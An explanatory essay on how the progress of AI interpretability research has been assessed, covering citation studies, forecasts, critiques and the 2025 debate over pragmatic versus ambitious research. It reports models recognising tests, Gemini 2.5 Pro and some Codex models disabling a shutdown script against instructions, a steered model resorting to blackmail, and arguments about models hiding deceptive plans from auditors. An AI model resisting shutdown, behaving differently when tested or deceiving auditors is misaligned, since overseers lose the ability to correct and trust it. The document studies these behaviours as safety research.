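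In the Sonnet 4.5 report, Anthropic recommended making such audits a standard part of safety testing before release. Its 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5 again includes evidence from inside the model. Sonnet 5's outputs mention being tested significantly more often than those of earlier models, and its internal representations appear to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company reports only modest effects on behaviour so far but says the trend deserves close attention.

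## How the field's overall progress has been judged

Interpretability research has no common scale for comparing a probe that detects harmful requests, a steering method that performs worse than a plain prompt, and an audit that changes how a company interprets its own safety tests. Results for individual methods therefore don't show how well the field as a whole is doing. People have still judged the field by counting citations, surveying colleagues, setting targets or making predictions, and critics and defenders have argued over its record.

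### Citations and a survey

The most thorough count comes from natural language processing (NLP), the part of AI that deals with text. In *From Insights to Actions*, Mosbach, Gautam and colleagues (2024) tested the complaint that interpretability research has little effect on work outside the field. They defined interpretability research broadly, as all work that aims at a deeper understanding of how NLP systems behave or function internally. This includes studies of where models fail, as well as work on circuits and probes.

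"From Insights to Actions" built a citation graph of 185,384 papers, made up of every paper published from 2018 to 2023 at ACL and EMNLP, the two leading NLP conferences, along with the papers these cite and the papers that cite them. The conferences sort their papers into tracks, and since 2020 one track has been for interpretability and analysis. For papers from elsewhere, a classifier predicted the track from the title and abstract. It separated interpretability from other work with 78% accuracy on one check and 88% on another, so many papers in the graph probably have the wrong label.

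Citation totals are misleading because a few famous papers receive a large share of the citations. Mosbach and colleagues therefore used the citation success index, which is the probability that a random paper from one group has more citations than a random paper from another. Suppose three papers in group A have 2, 5 and 30 citations, and three in group B have 1, 4 and 100. The paper from A has more citations in five of the nine possible pairs, so A's index against B is about 56%. B's average is nearly three times A's, but only because of the paper with 100 citations.

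For 2023, the index of interpretability papers against machine translation papers was 57.1%. Only two tracks, ethics and large language models, beat interpretability that year. Most citations to interpretability papers came from outside the subfield, though this was also true of other tracks. Interpretability ranked second, behind large language models, in how often its papers lie on the shortest citation path between two others, which indicates how far a paper connects separate areas.

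In spring 2024, researchers surveyed 138 people in NLP, 61% of whom did not work on interpretability. Of these respondents, 133 called interpretability research important. Most agreed that NLP would have progressed more slowly over the previous five years without it, but not that progress would have been impossible. Among those outside the subfield, 60% had got research ideas from it, and 65% said it had changed their picture of what models can and can't do. Opinions varied by application, with 72% considering interpretability very important for research on bias and 31% considering it unimportant for engineering large language models.

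People who think a subject is worthless rarely answer surveys about it, so the figure of 133 out of 138 probably overstates support for interpretability. PhD students made up 41% of the respondents, and only five were full professors. One respondent objected that the questions covered whether interpretability helps, but not whether it helps more than other uses of the same time and money.

Respondents who worked on interpretability, read a lot of it or often used its concepts rated its effect on progress lower than the others did. Mosbach and colleagues suggest that these respondents may know the field better, or that they also read its average papers while outsiders mostly read the famous ones. Either way, their ratings deserve some weight, since people usually have reason to speak well of their own field.

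The researchers sorted 556 papers by theme to see what form the influence took. These included 456 papers from outside interpretability that the search engine Semantic Scholar had automatically labelled as "highly influenced" by one of the ten most-cited interpretability papers. Over a third of the 456 proposed new methods, such as ways to reduce bias. This disproves the claim that interpretability never leads to new methods, but the figure doesn't show how often it does, because the researchers chose these papers for having been influenced by interpretability.

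Mosbach and colleagues also looked at the 50 most-cited papers from outside interpretability. These often cited interpretability work, but 28 of them were not labeled "highly influenced" by any of it. The researchers conclude that the most influential work in NLP acknowledges interpretability findings without being driven by them. This is plausible, but the other 22 papers did have the label, which is assigned automatically, so the conclusion depends partly on the label's accuracy.

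A citation can't show that an explanation is correct. The researchers who found a song-title neuron in BERT could have published the finding after looking at one dataset, and others might have cited it for years. The graph also starts from two conferences and leaves out the main machine learning conferences, the online forums and the company blogs where much mechanistic work appears. It ends with the 2023 conferences, before most SAE papers appeared. The study is good evidence that broad analysis of language models had influenced NLP by then, but it gives little information about attempts to reverse-engineer the models.

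Several respondents objected to measuring impact on NLP at all. They valued the research as science, and one wrote, "It's cool! That's enough for me."

### A target for 2027

Setting a target in advance at least gives people something to check later. In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in April 2025 that the company aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also expected that, on its current path, interpretability would become an "MRI for AI" within five to ten years (2030 to 2035), meaning a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced models.

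Amodei based his optimism on recent results. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, and had traced how a model gets from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In an auditing game, several teams had found a planted fault, some of them using interpretability tools. He conceded that a gap remained between such findings and practical value. He also guessed that even a small model may contain a billion concepts or more, in which case 30 million would be at most 3%.

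Amodei's target is hard to check because he didn't define "reliably" or "most", and nobody has a complete list of a model's problems. Deliberately planted faults can stand in for that list. In AuditBench, tools that read or changed activations gave an AI agent only modest help in finding such faults, even in the favourable case. By that test, the field was not close to the target in early 2026. However, a more capable agent might have done better, and natural faults may be easier or harder to find than planted ones.

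Anthropic has reported progress in using interpretability methods, and an October 2026 update to its safety roadmap described interpretability as an important part of how it assesses its models' alignment. But a company can use a tool in every audit without knowing what share of the problems it catches. One of the newer tools translates a model's activations into English. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a blog post about the method, the translations indicated that Claude regarded 26% of the problems in a coding benchmark as a test, compared with under 1% of real conversations, although Claude's own words didn't reveal this. The post adds that Anthropic's paper acknowledges structural problems with the method. Detecting when a model suspects a test is useful, but a general audit would have to detect many other things as well.

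Amodei wrote to persuade others to invest in interpretability before AI became much more powerful, and he mentioned that Anthropic hoped to gain a commercial advantage from it. His target is therefore better evidence of the company's intentions than of the odds of success.

### Ten predictions about one paper

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, made predictions that were easier to check. On 5 May 2024, he gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next SAE paper might do. The paper, which found the Golden Gate Bridge feature, appeared later that month, and Casper assessed his predictions in *EIS XIII*. A page on the prediction market site Manifold, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, later reproduced the list.

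| Prediction | Probability | Achieved, according to Casper |
|---|---|---|
| People look at what activates SAE features and judge whether it makes sense | 99% | yes |
| Turning hand-picked features up or down changes the model's behaviour | 95% | yes |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | yes |
| Fine-tuning through SAE features beats methods such as LoRA | 20% | no |
| Inserting the SAE removes harmful abilities nobody had foreseen | 20% | no |
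| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour present in the SAE's training data | 25% | no |
| Researchers find and fix a fault absent from that data | 5% | no |
| Poor SAE reconstructions reveal unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks | 15% | no |
| Researchers train the model against disturbances to SAE features | 10% | no |
| SAEs make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit them | 5% | no |

The first three had happened in earlier work. Casper thought that most of the others would be useful only if the SAE also beat simpler methods. He gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and −*p* points for each thing it didn't, where *p* was the probability he had assigned to it. The three successes added 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.20 = 0.26 points, and the seven failures subtracted 1.00, for a total score of −0.74. He concluded that the paper had "underperformed" his expectations.

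The score is weak evidence for that conclusion. Under this rule, it equals the number of things the paper did minus the sum of the probabilities, here 3 − 3.74 = −0.74. Since the paper could only do a whole number of things, the score could not have been zero. If the ten events are independent, the outcome that occurred was the single most likely one on Casper's own figures, and there was about a one in three chance that none of the seven harder things would happen. The rule also weights every item equally, so a fourth success would have raised the score to +0.26 whether it was the most or least likely of the seven.

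Casper's list is more useful than his score because it specified in advance what practical success would look like. A market on Manifold let people bet on whether at least eight of the ten items would be achieved by 26 May 2025, for a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. Three were already done, so this required five of the remaining seven. The market resolved to "no", but only 18 people had traded on it, and its creator assumed that answer after inviting objections, without publishing an item-by-item count.

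Later tests offer some evidence on the harder items. SAEs did badly in AxBench, which comes close to testing the last item because it steered models towards concepts that researchers had not selected to suit SAEs. They did better in Jørgensen and Hansen's study, but the researchers selected the features. In AuditBench, an SAE helped an agent to find one planted behaviour, but other tools did better and the agent didn't have to fix anything. The ten items also leave out suggesting hypotheses about data, which SAEs did with news headlines in one of their better results.

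Casper suspected that Anthropic's approach was better explained by "safety washing" than by practical safety work. He pointed to a policy memo claiming that recent advances had resolved the "black box" problem. Commenters replied that the memo came from the investment firm a16z, and that Anthropic's researchers had said plainly that much remained to be done. Casper called these points "basically fair", but still thought broad claims in Anthropic's papers contributed to the misconception. Another commenter argued that testing SAEs on a large model was worthwhile in itself, since independent researchers couldn't run that experiment.

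### How much of a model an explanation has to cover

Other critics doubt that anyone can explain a large model well enough to matter. Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, compare AI models with the weather, which meteorologists predict without following every molecule. A current model's parameters take up terabytes. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that if a paragraph could capture what those parameters do, developers could probably build a much smaller model that did the same. A short explanation will leave out rare cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

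The linguist Christopher Potts answers a similar argument in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*. He points out that people designed neural networks and can inspect them completely, so they ought to be easier to understand than living things. Biologists haven't given up on those. This is a good reason to keep trying, but it doesn't settle what level of detail to study. Hendrycks and Hiscott also use the example of biology, noting that biologists don't start from subatomic particles.

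Experiments on real models give some support to the idea that short explanations leave a lot out. In December 2023, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind and others debated the point in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*. In one of their examples, replacing an induction head with a short program that only continued patterns would recover perhaps 10–20% of the performance lost by ablating the head. Another head, in GPT-2 small, lowers the probability of words that the model would otherwise copy from earlier in the text. A broad version of that explanation accounted for 77% of the head's effect, but a more specific version accounted for only 30–40%.

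In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability*, Segerie (2023) cites a similar case. After four refinements to their hypothesis about induction heads in a two-layer model, researchers at Redwood restored 86% of the performance, but they didn't expect to reach hypotheses that people could fully understand.

The sceptics in the 2023 debate wanted explanations to account for about 99% of performance. Their reason was that even a weak language model gets most of the way to a strong one, if the starting point is a model that knows only how common each word is. Suppose, with invented figures, that this crude model has a loss of 7.0, an older language model 2.1 and a newer one 2.0. An explanation that recovers 98% of the newer model's advantage has a loss of

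7.0 − 0.98 × (7.0 − 2.0) = 2.1.

The sceptics estimated that a 98% explanation of GPT-4 would perform only about as well as its predecessor, GPT-3.5, though they called this a rough calculation that needed checking. Such an explanation may have missed everything that makes GPT-4 more capable, including whatever makes it more dangerous.

Half a year later, Gao and colleagues' SAE for GPT-4 supported the general point. It recovered about 98% of the loss, but using it in the model lowered performance by as much as removing most of the training compute would have. The SAE only reconstructed activations, and nobody had explained most of its features.

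Nanda found the argument compelling but did not fully accept it. He thought the newer model might be much better in a few crucial places and about the same elsewhere, so researchers could explain those places without explaining everything. Replacing part of a network can also disrupt the rest for reasons unrelated to the explanation, so not all of the lost performance comes from missing understanding. He admitted he would be notably less optimistic if the field needed 99%.

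The right threshold depends on what the explanation is for. Nanda thought ruling out a hidden dangerous feature would take something like 99.9%. Diagnosing a particular problem can take much less. For example, Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 was informative even though the features it used explained little of the model's ordinary behaviour.

Nanda's expectations later became more modest. In a July 2025 interview with Rob Wiblin, he said he had moved from a "low chance of incredibly big deal" to a "high chance of medium big deal". He had seen the ambitious version of interpretability fall short at DeepMind, where the team he runs had given up its focus on SAEs that spring.

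### Whether other methods do the job better

Segerie went through Nanda's list of reasons for thinking that interpretability would make AI safer, and concluded that other approaches would probably be better for almost any purpose. He warned readers that he had deliberately overstated his claims to start a discussion.

Segerie claimed that interpretability mostly explains phenomena after people have discovered them by other means. For example, researchers measuring models' performance during training saw them suddenly learn to copy patterns, and only afterwards connected this with induction heads. Segerie asked for counterexamples. There is a small one in the study of the name task, which he cites to show how laborious such work is. Wang and colleagues used the circuit they had found to design sentences that would mislead the model. But they were predicting the behaviour of a model they already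 had, and Segerie was mainly interested in predicting future systems.

His case against using interpretability to detect deception has held up fairly well. He wrote that if DeepMind announced it had caught a language model deceiving people, it would most likely have done so through ordinary prompting. In AuditBench, the best tools were indeed ones that prompted the model in unusual ways. Potts, who defends the field, concedes a similar point. When an update to GPT-4o made it flatter users excessively, people noticed the problem from its behaviour and fixed it by changing its training and instructions. As far as the public knows, no one used a circuit or a feature. In August 2025, Potts still could not point to a safety success for interpretability. If his livelihood depended on judging a model's risks, he would rely mainly on adversarial testing of its behaviour in the near term, but also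 invest seriously in interpretability for when such tests began to fail.

The audit of Sonnet 4.5, published later that year, is the best candidate for the success he thought the field lacked. It examined a model's awareness of being tested, where behavioural tests are least reliable.

These experiments can't settle another of Segerie's arguments, which comes from the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. A model might behave well because it thinks this is a good way to gain influence, and form a plan to deceive people only when an opportunity arises. An auditor who inspected it earlier would find no plan because none would exist yet. Researchers train the models in auditing games to have hidden behaviours, so a method's success in these games can't show that it would detect a disposition to form such a plan later.

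Segerie was most confident in rejecting the idea of listing every feature in a model and checking the list for dangerous ones. A feature for guns, for example, might belong to a model that would use a gun or to one that recognises guns in order to warn people. Abilities such as hacking also arise from combinations of harmless features. Korznikov and colleagues later gave a separate reason for doubt by showing that leading SAE designs missed most of the rare features in artificial data. Both arguments are strong reasons not to treat a list of features as a guarantee of safety, but much weaker reasons not to use features as clues. The participants in the 2023 debate who shared many of Segerie's doubts thought he was too pessimistic about less ambitious ways of studying a model's internals, and that some speculative research was worth funding even without a clear account of how it would help.

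### What counts as a return

Hendrycks and Hiscott judge the field's record most harshly, claiming that its returns after more than a decade are "roughly nonexistent". They cite several methods that raised hopes and then disappointed, including saliency maps, the BERT neuron and SAEs for detecting harmful requests. They also point out that images made to visualise what a neuron responds to often look strange and abstract unless researchers pick the best ones. They add that DeepMind spent months studying one circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and that the resulting explanation worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

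These failures are real, but some of the evidence is narrower than the claim. Some saliency methods passed the randomisation tests that others failed. Most saliency methods were not attempts to reverse-engineer a network, so their failures are weak evidence about mechanistic interpretability. The baseline that beat SAEs was a linear probe, which itself reads the model's activations. Hendrycks and Hiscott list what the field produced but don't give a figure for what it cost or compare it with other kinds of AI research.

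They recommend representation engineering, which Hendrycks helped to develop. It works with patterns of activity across many neurons, without tracing the mechanisms behind them. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attack, but their article doesn't compare it with simpler methods, even though they cite such comparisons against SAEs. On AxBench's steering test, difference in means, a simple method of this general kind, did only slightly better than SAEs and far worse than prompting. Representation engineering may well be better than SAEs, but this result suggests that it also does poorly against simple baselines.

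Potts answers the charge of no returns by listing improvements. Besides the image classifier from 2013 and the architectures inspired by induction heads, he mentions register tokens, which are extra tokens that improve image models, and better ways of steering language models. How much of an improvement the steering methods are depends on what they are compared with. Potts appears to mean methods related to representation finetuning, which trains small changes to a model's activations. In the talk *State of Interpretability & Ideas for Scaling Up*, Atticus Geiger said that researchers had so far benchmarked representation finetuning only on standard finetuning tasks. AxBench later tested methods of this family on steering, and they did much better than SAEs but worse than prompting.

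Potts also counts less formal work, such as the studies of how models keep track of word order that helped researchers give them longer context windows. He calls this work, and much of the free-form analysis behind other advances, interpretability "in a broad sense". This definition is so wide that almost any improvement that began with a careful look at a model is a success for interpretability, and it is hard to imagine evidence against the field. Hendrycks and Hiscott have the opposite problem, since they count failed saliency maps against mechanistic interpretability but treat their own work on activations as an alternative to it.

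Much of the disagreement about returns is therefore about which research to include. Studying models has clearly helped people improve them, as Potts's examples and the survey by Mosbach and colleagues indicate. There is much less evidence that reverse-engineering circuits or features has helped. The strongest example is probably the work on induction heads, but nobody can say how much sooner the new architectures arrived because of that work.

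Potts ends with encouragement for discouraged colleagues. He writes that people once dismissed number theory, information theory and neural networks as obscure or irrelevant, and that all three later became essential. But his list includes only fields that succeeded. To estimate interpretability's chances from such cases, one would also need to know how many dismissed fields never became important.

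## The dispute over how soon research should show results

Nobody knows how many neglected fields eventually prove valuable, but researchers must decide how long to continue with work that has produced nothing useful. Three answers appeared in December 2025. On 1 December, Neel Nanda announced that his team at Google DeepMind had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to what it calls pragmatic interpretability. On 5 December, Leo Gao of OpenAI defended the ambitious goal. On 9 December, David Bau's *In Defense of Curiosity* argued for research that has no practical aim. In 2026, Orgad and colleagues proposed judging interpretability research by the decisions it makes possible.

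### A signal within two weeks

The DeepMind team wants to help the world prepare for artificial general intelligence, usually meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends starting a project with a "North Star", a problem whose solution would bring that goal closer, and then choosing a proxy task that researchers can attempt on existing models. For example, future models may behave well only because they recognise a test. Researchers can't study those models yet, but they can take a current model that does this and try to stop it recognising tests. The team doesn't consider better reconstruction by sparse autoencoders a good proxy task, because it sees no clear North Star that this would help solve.

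Researchers should then try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt, reading the reasoning a model writes before its answer, or training a probe, and develop something new only if these fail. The team did this when Gemini 2.5 Pro seemed to resist being switched off. While the model was working through a series of maths problems, a message warned that the computer would shut it down before it had finished. Sometimes it disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown. In its written reasoning, the model seemed confused about which instruction took priority. When the researchers stated in the prompt that shutting down did, it always complied, so they stopped without studying its activations. Palisade, another research group, later found that some Codex models still occasionally resisted after the same clarification, so confusion about priority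 may not explain the behaviour in every model.

Researchers can also let curiosity guide a project, within limits. They should start with something likely to matter in future systems and decide in advance when to review the work. The team itself aims for a good signal within two weeks. By the review, researchers should have found a task that confirms their insight, even if nobody had thought of that task at the start. If not, they may extend the deadline once.

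One project under the team's supervision compared an ordinary model with a version trained to reason at length. They differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model goes back over its work. When the researchers had the ordinary model continue from "Wait", it could backtrack fairly well too, so perhaps it had the skill but didn't use it at the right times. The researchers tested this with an experiment nobody had planned when the project began. They had the ordinary model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to determine when to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

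AI timelines, or beliefs about when AGI will arrive, matter to this dispute because late results may be useless. As an invented example, suppose a quick project would yield a benefit of 1 within a year, and a slow one would yield 5 after eight years, but only if AGI hasn't arrived by then. If there is a 50% chance of having eight years, the slow project is worth 2.5 on average, more than the quick one. If the chance is 10%, it is worth only 0.5, and the quick project is better. The team offers no such calculation, but it says it considers AGI within two to five years likely enough to particularly value work that produces results in that period. Short timelines also make present models better stand-ins for the first dangerous ones, because models would have less time to change.

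The team would keep much of this approach even if AGI were twenty years away, because it expects research with frequent feedback to make more progress for the same effort.

The weak point in the calculation is the figure of 5. If the slow project has even a small chance of a breakthrough worth hundreds of times as much as the quick one, it can be the better choice even on quite short timelines, and nobody can estimate that chance in advance. The team accepts that strict time limits may cause researchers to miss such breakthroughs, and its members disagree about how much open-ended work to do. It replies that many researchers already favour basic science because they enjoy it, so the next researcher to choose a project should probably choose a pragmatic one. It also says that the two-week mark is a time to decide deliberately whether to go on, and that a project can continue if there are signs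 of progress. It would allow longer for some research, such as developing new architectures.

The team also warns against optimising a proxy task too hard. A lie detector that only catches models writing "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test set and still miss real strategic deception. Researchers should therefore keep looking for ways that success on the task could fail to reflect progress toward the goal, and change the task when this happens. This depends on the judgement of people who want their project to succeed, which is presumably why the team suggests reviewing progress with someone outside the project.

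Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, objects that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. The objection has some merit, because if success on the task is all that matters, an interpretability team that follows the simplest-method rule may end up doing little interpretability. The DeepMind team has already accepted that much of what it proposes isn't mechanistic interpretability in the usual sense, and says it doesn't care about the name. It adds that a proxy task can test understanding, such as finding the smallest change to a prompt that stops a model from deceiving.

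### Full understanding, starting small

Gao compares two ways of finding a fault in a computer program. A programmer can print a few values and guess from them what is happening, or use a debugger to examine the program as it runs. The printed values are often misleading, and the debugger then reveals wrong assumptions that the programmer didn't know about. Gao thinks a mechanistic account of a model would have the same advantage over partial methods, especially when several explanations fit the model's outward behaviour, as they would if it were scheming.

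Gao also expects AGI to look very different from present models, so a safety method that works for unknown reasons may stop working without warning. People who understand why a method works can better judge which changes would break it. He agrees with the DeepMind team that a field needs feedback, but thinks ambitious work already gets it from tests of features and circuits, though no method is close to passing them.

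His evidence comes mainly from models built to be easier to understand. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained small language models on Python code. After each training step, they kept only the largest weights in each part of the network and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron could then exchange information with only a few others, which discouraged the model from spreading a concept across many neurons.

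The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it, replacing everything else with its average over the training data. At equal task performance, the circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were also necessary.

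In one task, the model had to close a quotation with the same kind of mark that opened it. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, where a node is a single neuron or a channel that a component reads or writes. One neuron detects an opening quotation mark, and another activates positively for double marks and negatively for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where it determines which closing mark the model writes. For comparison, the 26 heads in the circuit for the name task contain 64 channels each, or 1,664 in total.

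Another circuit passed a harder test because researchers could use it to predict the model's mistakes. The model had to close a Python list with one bracket or, for a list inside another list, with two. The researchers found that it marks every opening bracket, averages these marks over all the text so far, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. If the threshold were 0.1 (an invented figure), two opening brackets in a text of 10 symbols would give an average of 0.2, and the model would close both. In a text of 40 symbols they would give 0.05, and it would close only one. The researchers therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists, and it did, even when they tested the full model. They also made it close a simple list twice by putting a stray opening bracket in a comment before the list.

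These explanations are unusually complete, and they predicted mistakes that nobody had been looking for, but the behaviour they explain is very simple. The researchers interpreted circuits by hand for only three of the tasks, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of the same ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to match the best models. The team hasn't been able to exceed tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the models interpretable. When Gao announced the work in a forum post of the same title, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo asked how it would scale, since a model's high-level goals presumably involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels.

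Gao and colleagues suggest two ways around this. They could build a series of sparse models, up to one as capable as GPT-3, and look for patterns that recur in ordinary models. They could also train a sparse model to imitate an ordinary one on a narrow but important subject, such as deception. In a first attempt to link two models, they changed the sparse model's representation of which quotation mark had opened a text and translated the change into the ordinary model's activations. The ordinary model became much more likely to use the other mark. The effect was weaker in a second attempt with a different task.

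A more serious problem is that the feedback itself may be misleading. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a replication by a researcher in Anthropic's fellowship programme, mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits. It then used the same kind of search on a nonsense task, continuing a sentence with "is" after a man's name and "when" after a woman's. The search found a circuit of about 30 nodes that performed the task with over 95% accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for the sensible version, choosing "he" or "she". So the search can build a circuit for something the model presumably never does.

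The replication also used a version of the name task in which the right pronoun matches the first of two people. In the sentences used for the search, one person was always a man and the other a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first name or by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second. On sentences with two men or two women, where only the first method works, the full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 0.81. Many of the 77 successful circuits gave it a probability near zero, which shows that they had reproduced the model's answers by a method the model wasn't using.

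Early in the project, the researcher switched from replacing activations with averages to replacing them with zeros, because zeros gave smaller circuits for the same performance. The researcher now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits. Researchers working on sparse autoencoders had made the same mistake. The replication doesn't refute OpenAI's account of the bracket circuit, which correctly predicted how the full model would fail. The researcher blames the search method and leaves open whether sparse training is promising.

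Gao had written that researchers would find flaws in their metrics and have to replace them, as happens in any healthy field. The replication fits that description, since it found a flaw and proposed looking for a better measure. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable* makes testing stricter in a different way, by examining whether individual weights make sense across all the training text and not only on one task.

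One reader of Gao's essay doubted that its goal was possible. The reader argued that no person could hold in mind everything a large model has learned from the world, and that even a reliable answer to one question would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere else in the model. If Gao settled for good but imperfect answers, the reader saw little difference between his programme and the pragmatic one. Gao had already granted in the essay that full understanding might be impossible, and he defends pursuing it as a large bet that would be very valuable if it succeeded. That is a reasonable case for someone to make the bet, but it doesn't help a particular researcher decide when to give it up. The reader still supported most of the research Gao listed and thought much of it more likely than other work to remain useful for future models.

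### Galileo's telescope

Bau first made his case in a short talk, when the organizers of a mechanistic interpretability workshop asked for his opinion of the DeepMind post. He answered with the history of glassmaking in Venice. By 1600, craftsmen on the island of Murano were making spectacles, a practical use of glass that changed many lives. In 1608, a Dutch spectacle-maker applied for a patent on a telescope, and the following year Galileo built his own and improved it with lenses he ground from Murano glass. The Venetian senators saw its military value and doubled his salary. Galileo then pointed it at the sky, where it had no military use, and found moons around Jupiter.

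Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity. For the first time, people have a second example of intelligence to study, and they can take it apart. They may be able to turn old philosophical questions about thinking, belief and meaning into scientific ones, and he would pursue these even without a practical reason.

A commenter on the DeepMind post, whom others there call Richard, made a related argument with safety in mind. He thinks that asking how each project will help within ten years steers people away from important science. Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had developed them. A smaller example from interpretability is the work on induction heads, which Orgad and colleagues credit with directly influencing the design of the Mamba architecture.

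Galileo's story supports patience less than it may seem to. He built his first telescope within days of hearing about the invention and was sketching the moon before the year was out, so he would have done well under a fairly strict time limit. His story supports letting researchers choose questions that have no practical use, which is different from letting them go years without an answer. One reader of Bau's essay also pointed out that Galileo wasn't idly curious, since he had long been thinking about whether the Earth moves. Bau agreed, revised the essay, and wrote that some questions matter more than others. He didn't explain how to recognise those questions, which is the hard part of choosing a project.

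Jack Lindsey's five-person team at Anthropic has perhaps the best recent record of exploratory work. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, the team picks an interesting question or behaviour and tries whatever seems promising, including features, probes and steering, until it works out what is going on. The steering work for the audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 began this way, when someone wondered what would happen if they steered the model towards thinking it was in real use. Lindsey thinks objective tasks are useful as a final check but not much help during the research, and he is wary of concentrating on them.

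A fixed task could have misled the team in that case. Several steering directions completely stopped the model from mentioning tests but did not lead it to blackmail, so a project that aimed only to stop those mentions might have ended too early. Using the amount of misbehaviour as the target would have been worse, since researchers can always find some way to make a model misbehave. The team had to explore further to learn what each direction did.

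Another project, led by Christina Lu, started from the vague question of what a chat model's "assistant" character is. The group spent a month or two without a clear goal before it found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. It then had something to test, such as whether holding the model to that direction would make it harder to jailbreak. The DeepMind team accepts that choosing proxy tasks at the start might have led nowhere. It attributes the success partly to Lindsey's good judgement and partly to his team's early access to new models that nobody else had studied, where there is usually something to find. It doesn't expect most readers to have either advantage. The DeepMind team is probably right about access, but researchers have to explore to develop good judgement about exploration.

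### Judging research by decisions

Orgad and colleagues call interpretability research actionable if its findings about a model lead someone to do something they wouldn't otherwise have done, towards a goal outside interpretability. For example, a developer might change the training data, a doctor might override a diagnosis, or a regulator might demand an audit. The goal can be better performance as well as safety, though some safety researchers consider better performance a risk.

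They measure this quality along two dimensions. Concreteness is how precisely the research specifies an action, which can range from a remark that the findings "could inform safety research" to exact instructions. Validation is how much evidence there is that the action works. A study that recommends a specific change to how companies train or run a model, but doesn't test it, is concrete but not validated. The best work scores high on both, such as methods that edit a single fact in a model, or a study that found new chess ideas in the program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

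The strongest reason to use this standard is that it makes researchers compare their method with what people would do without it. Interpretability researchers often compare their methods only with each other, which Orgad and colleagues liken to grading on a curve. When people act on an explanation, it can also fail publicly. The standard is hard to meet even for researchers who accept it. At a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability, 21.8% of submissions had at least one reviewer who found them insufficiently actionable.

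The yardstick's weakness is that an important early discovery may score as badly as a useless one. Geva and colleagues suggested in 2021 that certain layers of a language model work like a store of keys and values, where a pattern in the input retrieves a piece of information. Orgad and colleagues place this work low on both dimensions, along with the circuit for the name task. Yet the fact-editing methods they rate highest grew out of the 2021 work, and someone using the yardstick that year could not have known this would happen.

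They reply that exploratory work is essential and that they don't expect all research to be actionable immediately. They give Bau the same answer and add that the field will have more impact if it keeps track of what its findings make possible. This is sensible, but they don't say how long a piece of research may stay at the bottom of both scales.

### Six months without a result

A hypothetical project makes the positions easier to compare. Two university researchers are studying how a chat model comes to ignore an instruction from early in a long conversation. After six months, they have found several attention heads that seem to carry the instruction forward and that account for 40% of the effect. They have made no successful predictions, and their best method for getting the model to obey works no better than repeating the instruction.

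Under the DeepMind team's rules, the researchers studying a model that forgets its instructions would have stopped or changed course long before six months had passed. Six months is about thirteen two-week periods, enough to try many approaches to the same question. The team would want to know whether the researchers had started by reading the model's written reasoning and varying the prompts. It probably wouldn't tell them to drop the subject, since a model that forgets its instructions is a plausible safety problem.

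Gao's argument suggests looking at how the 40% figure has changed over time. If it was 10% in the first month and the researchers haven't relaxed their test, they are making progress, even though nobody else can use it yet. If it has been 40% since the second month, the feedback he values is a reason to try something else. He sets no deadline. Bau would presumably care less about the figure or how long the work takes, as long as the question was deep, and this one could lead to a better understanding of what it means for a model to have a goal.

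The project is low on both of Orgad and colleagues' scales. They might advise the researchers to decide who would use an answer. An obvious candidate is a developer choosing where to put safety instructions, who would want a comparison with simply repeating the instructions. Following Lindsey's practice would mean exploring more with different tools, but six months is several times longer than it took to find a direction for the assistant project.

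Suppose that in the seventh month the researchers correctly predict, from what they know about the heads, that a long quotation placed just after an instruction will make the model stop following the instruction. For the DeepMind team, a correct and non-obvious prediction like this can serve as the proxy task. Gao's team counted similar predictions as evidence for its account of the bracket circuit. Orgad and colleagues would still want someone to act on the prediction, but the action is now easy to identify and test. The groups would disagree widely about what to do in the sixth month but agree on most of it in the seventh, so a good part of the dispute is about what researchers should do before they have such a result.

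### Where the positions conflict

The dispute is partly about emphasis. The DeepMind team says ambitious reverse-engineering should continue as one bet among several, and that it would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked. Gao thinks open-ended exploration produces a disproportionate share of breakthroughs, but also that a field needs feedback to stay healthy. Bau begins with an account of how important spectacles were. He singles out the chess study for praise because it taught people something new. Orgad and colleagues also single it out, because the grandmasters could use it.

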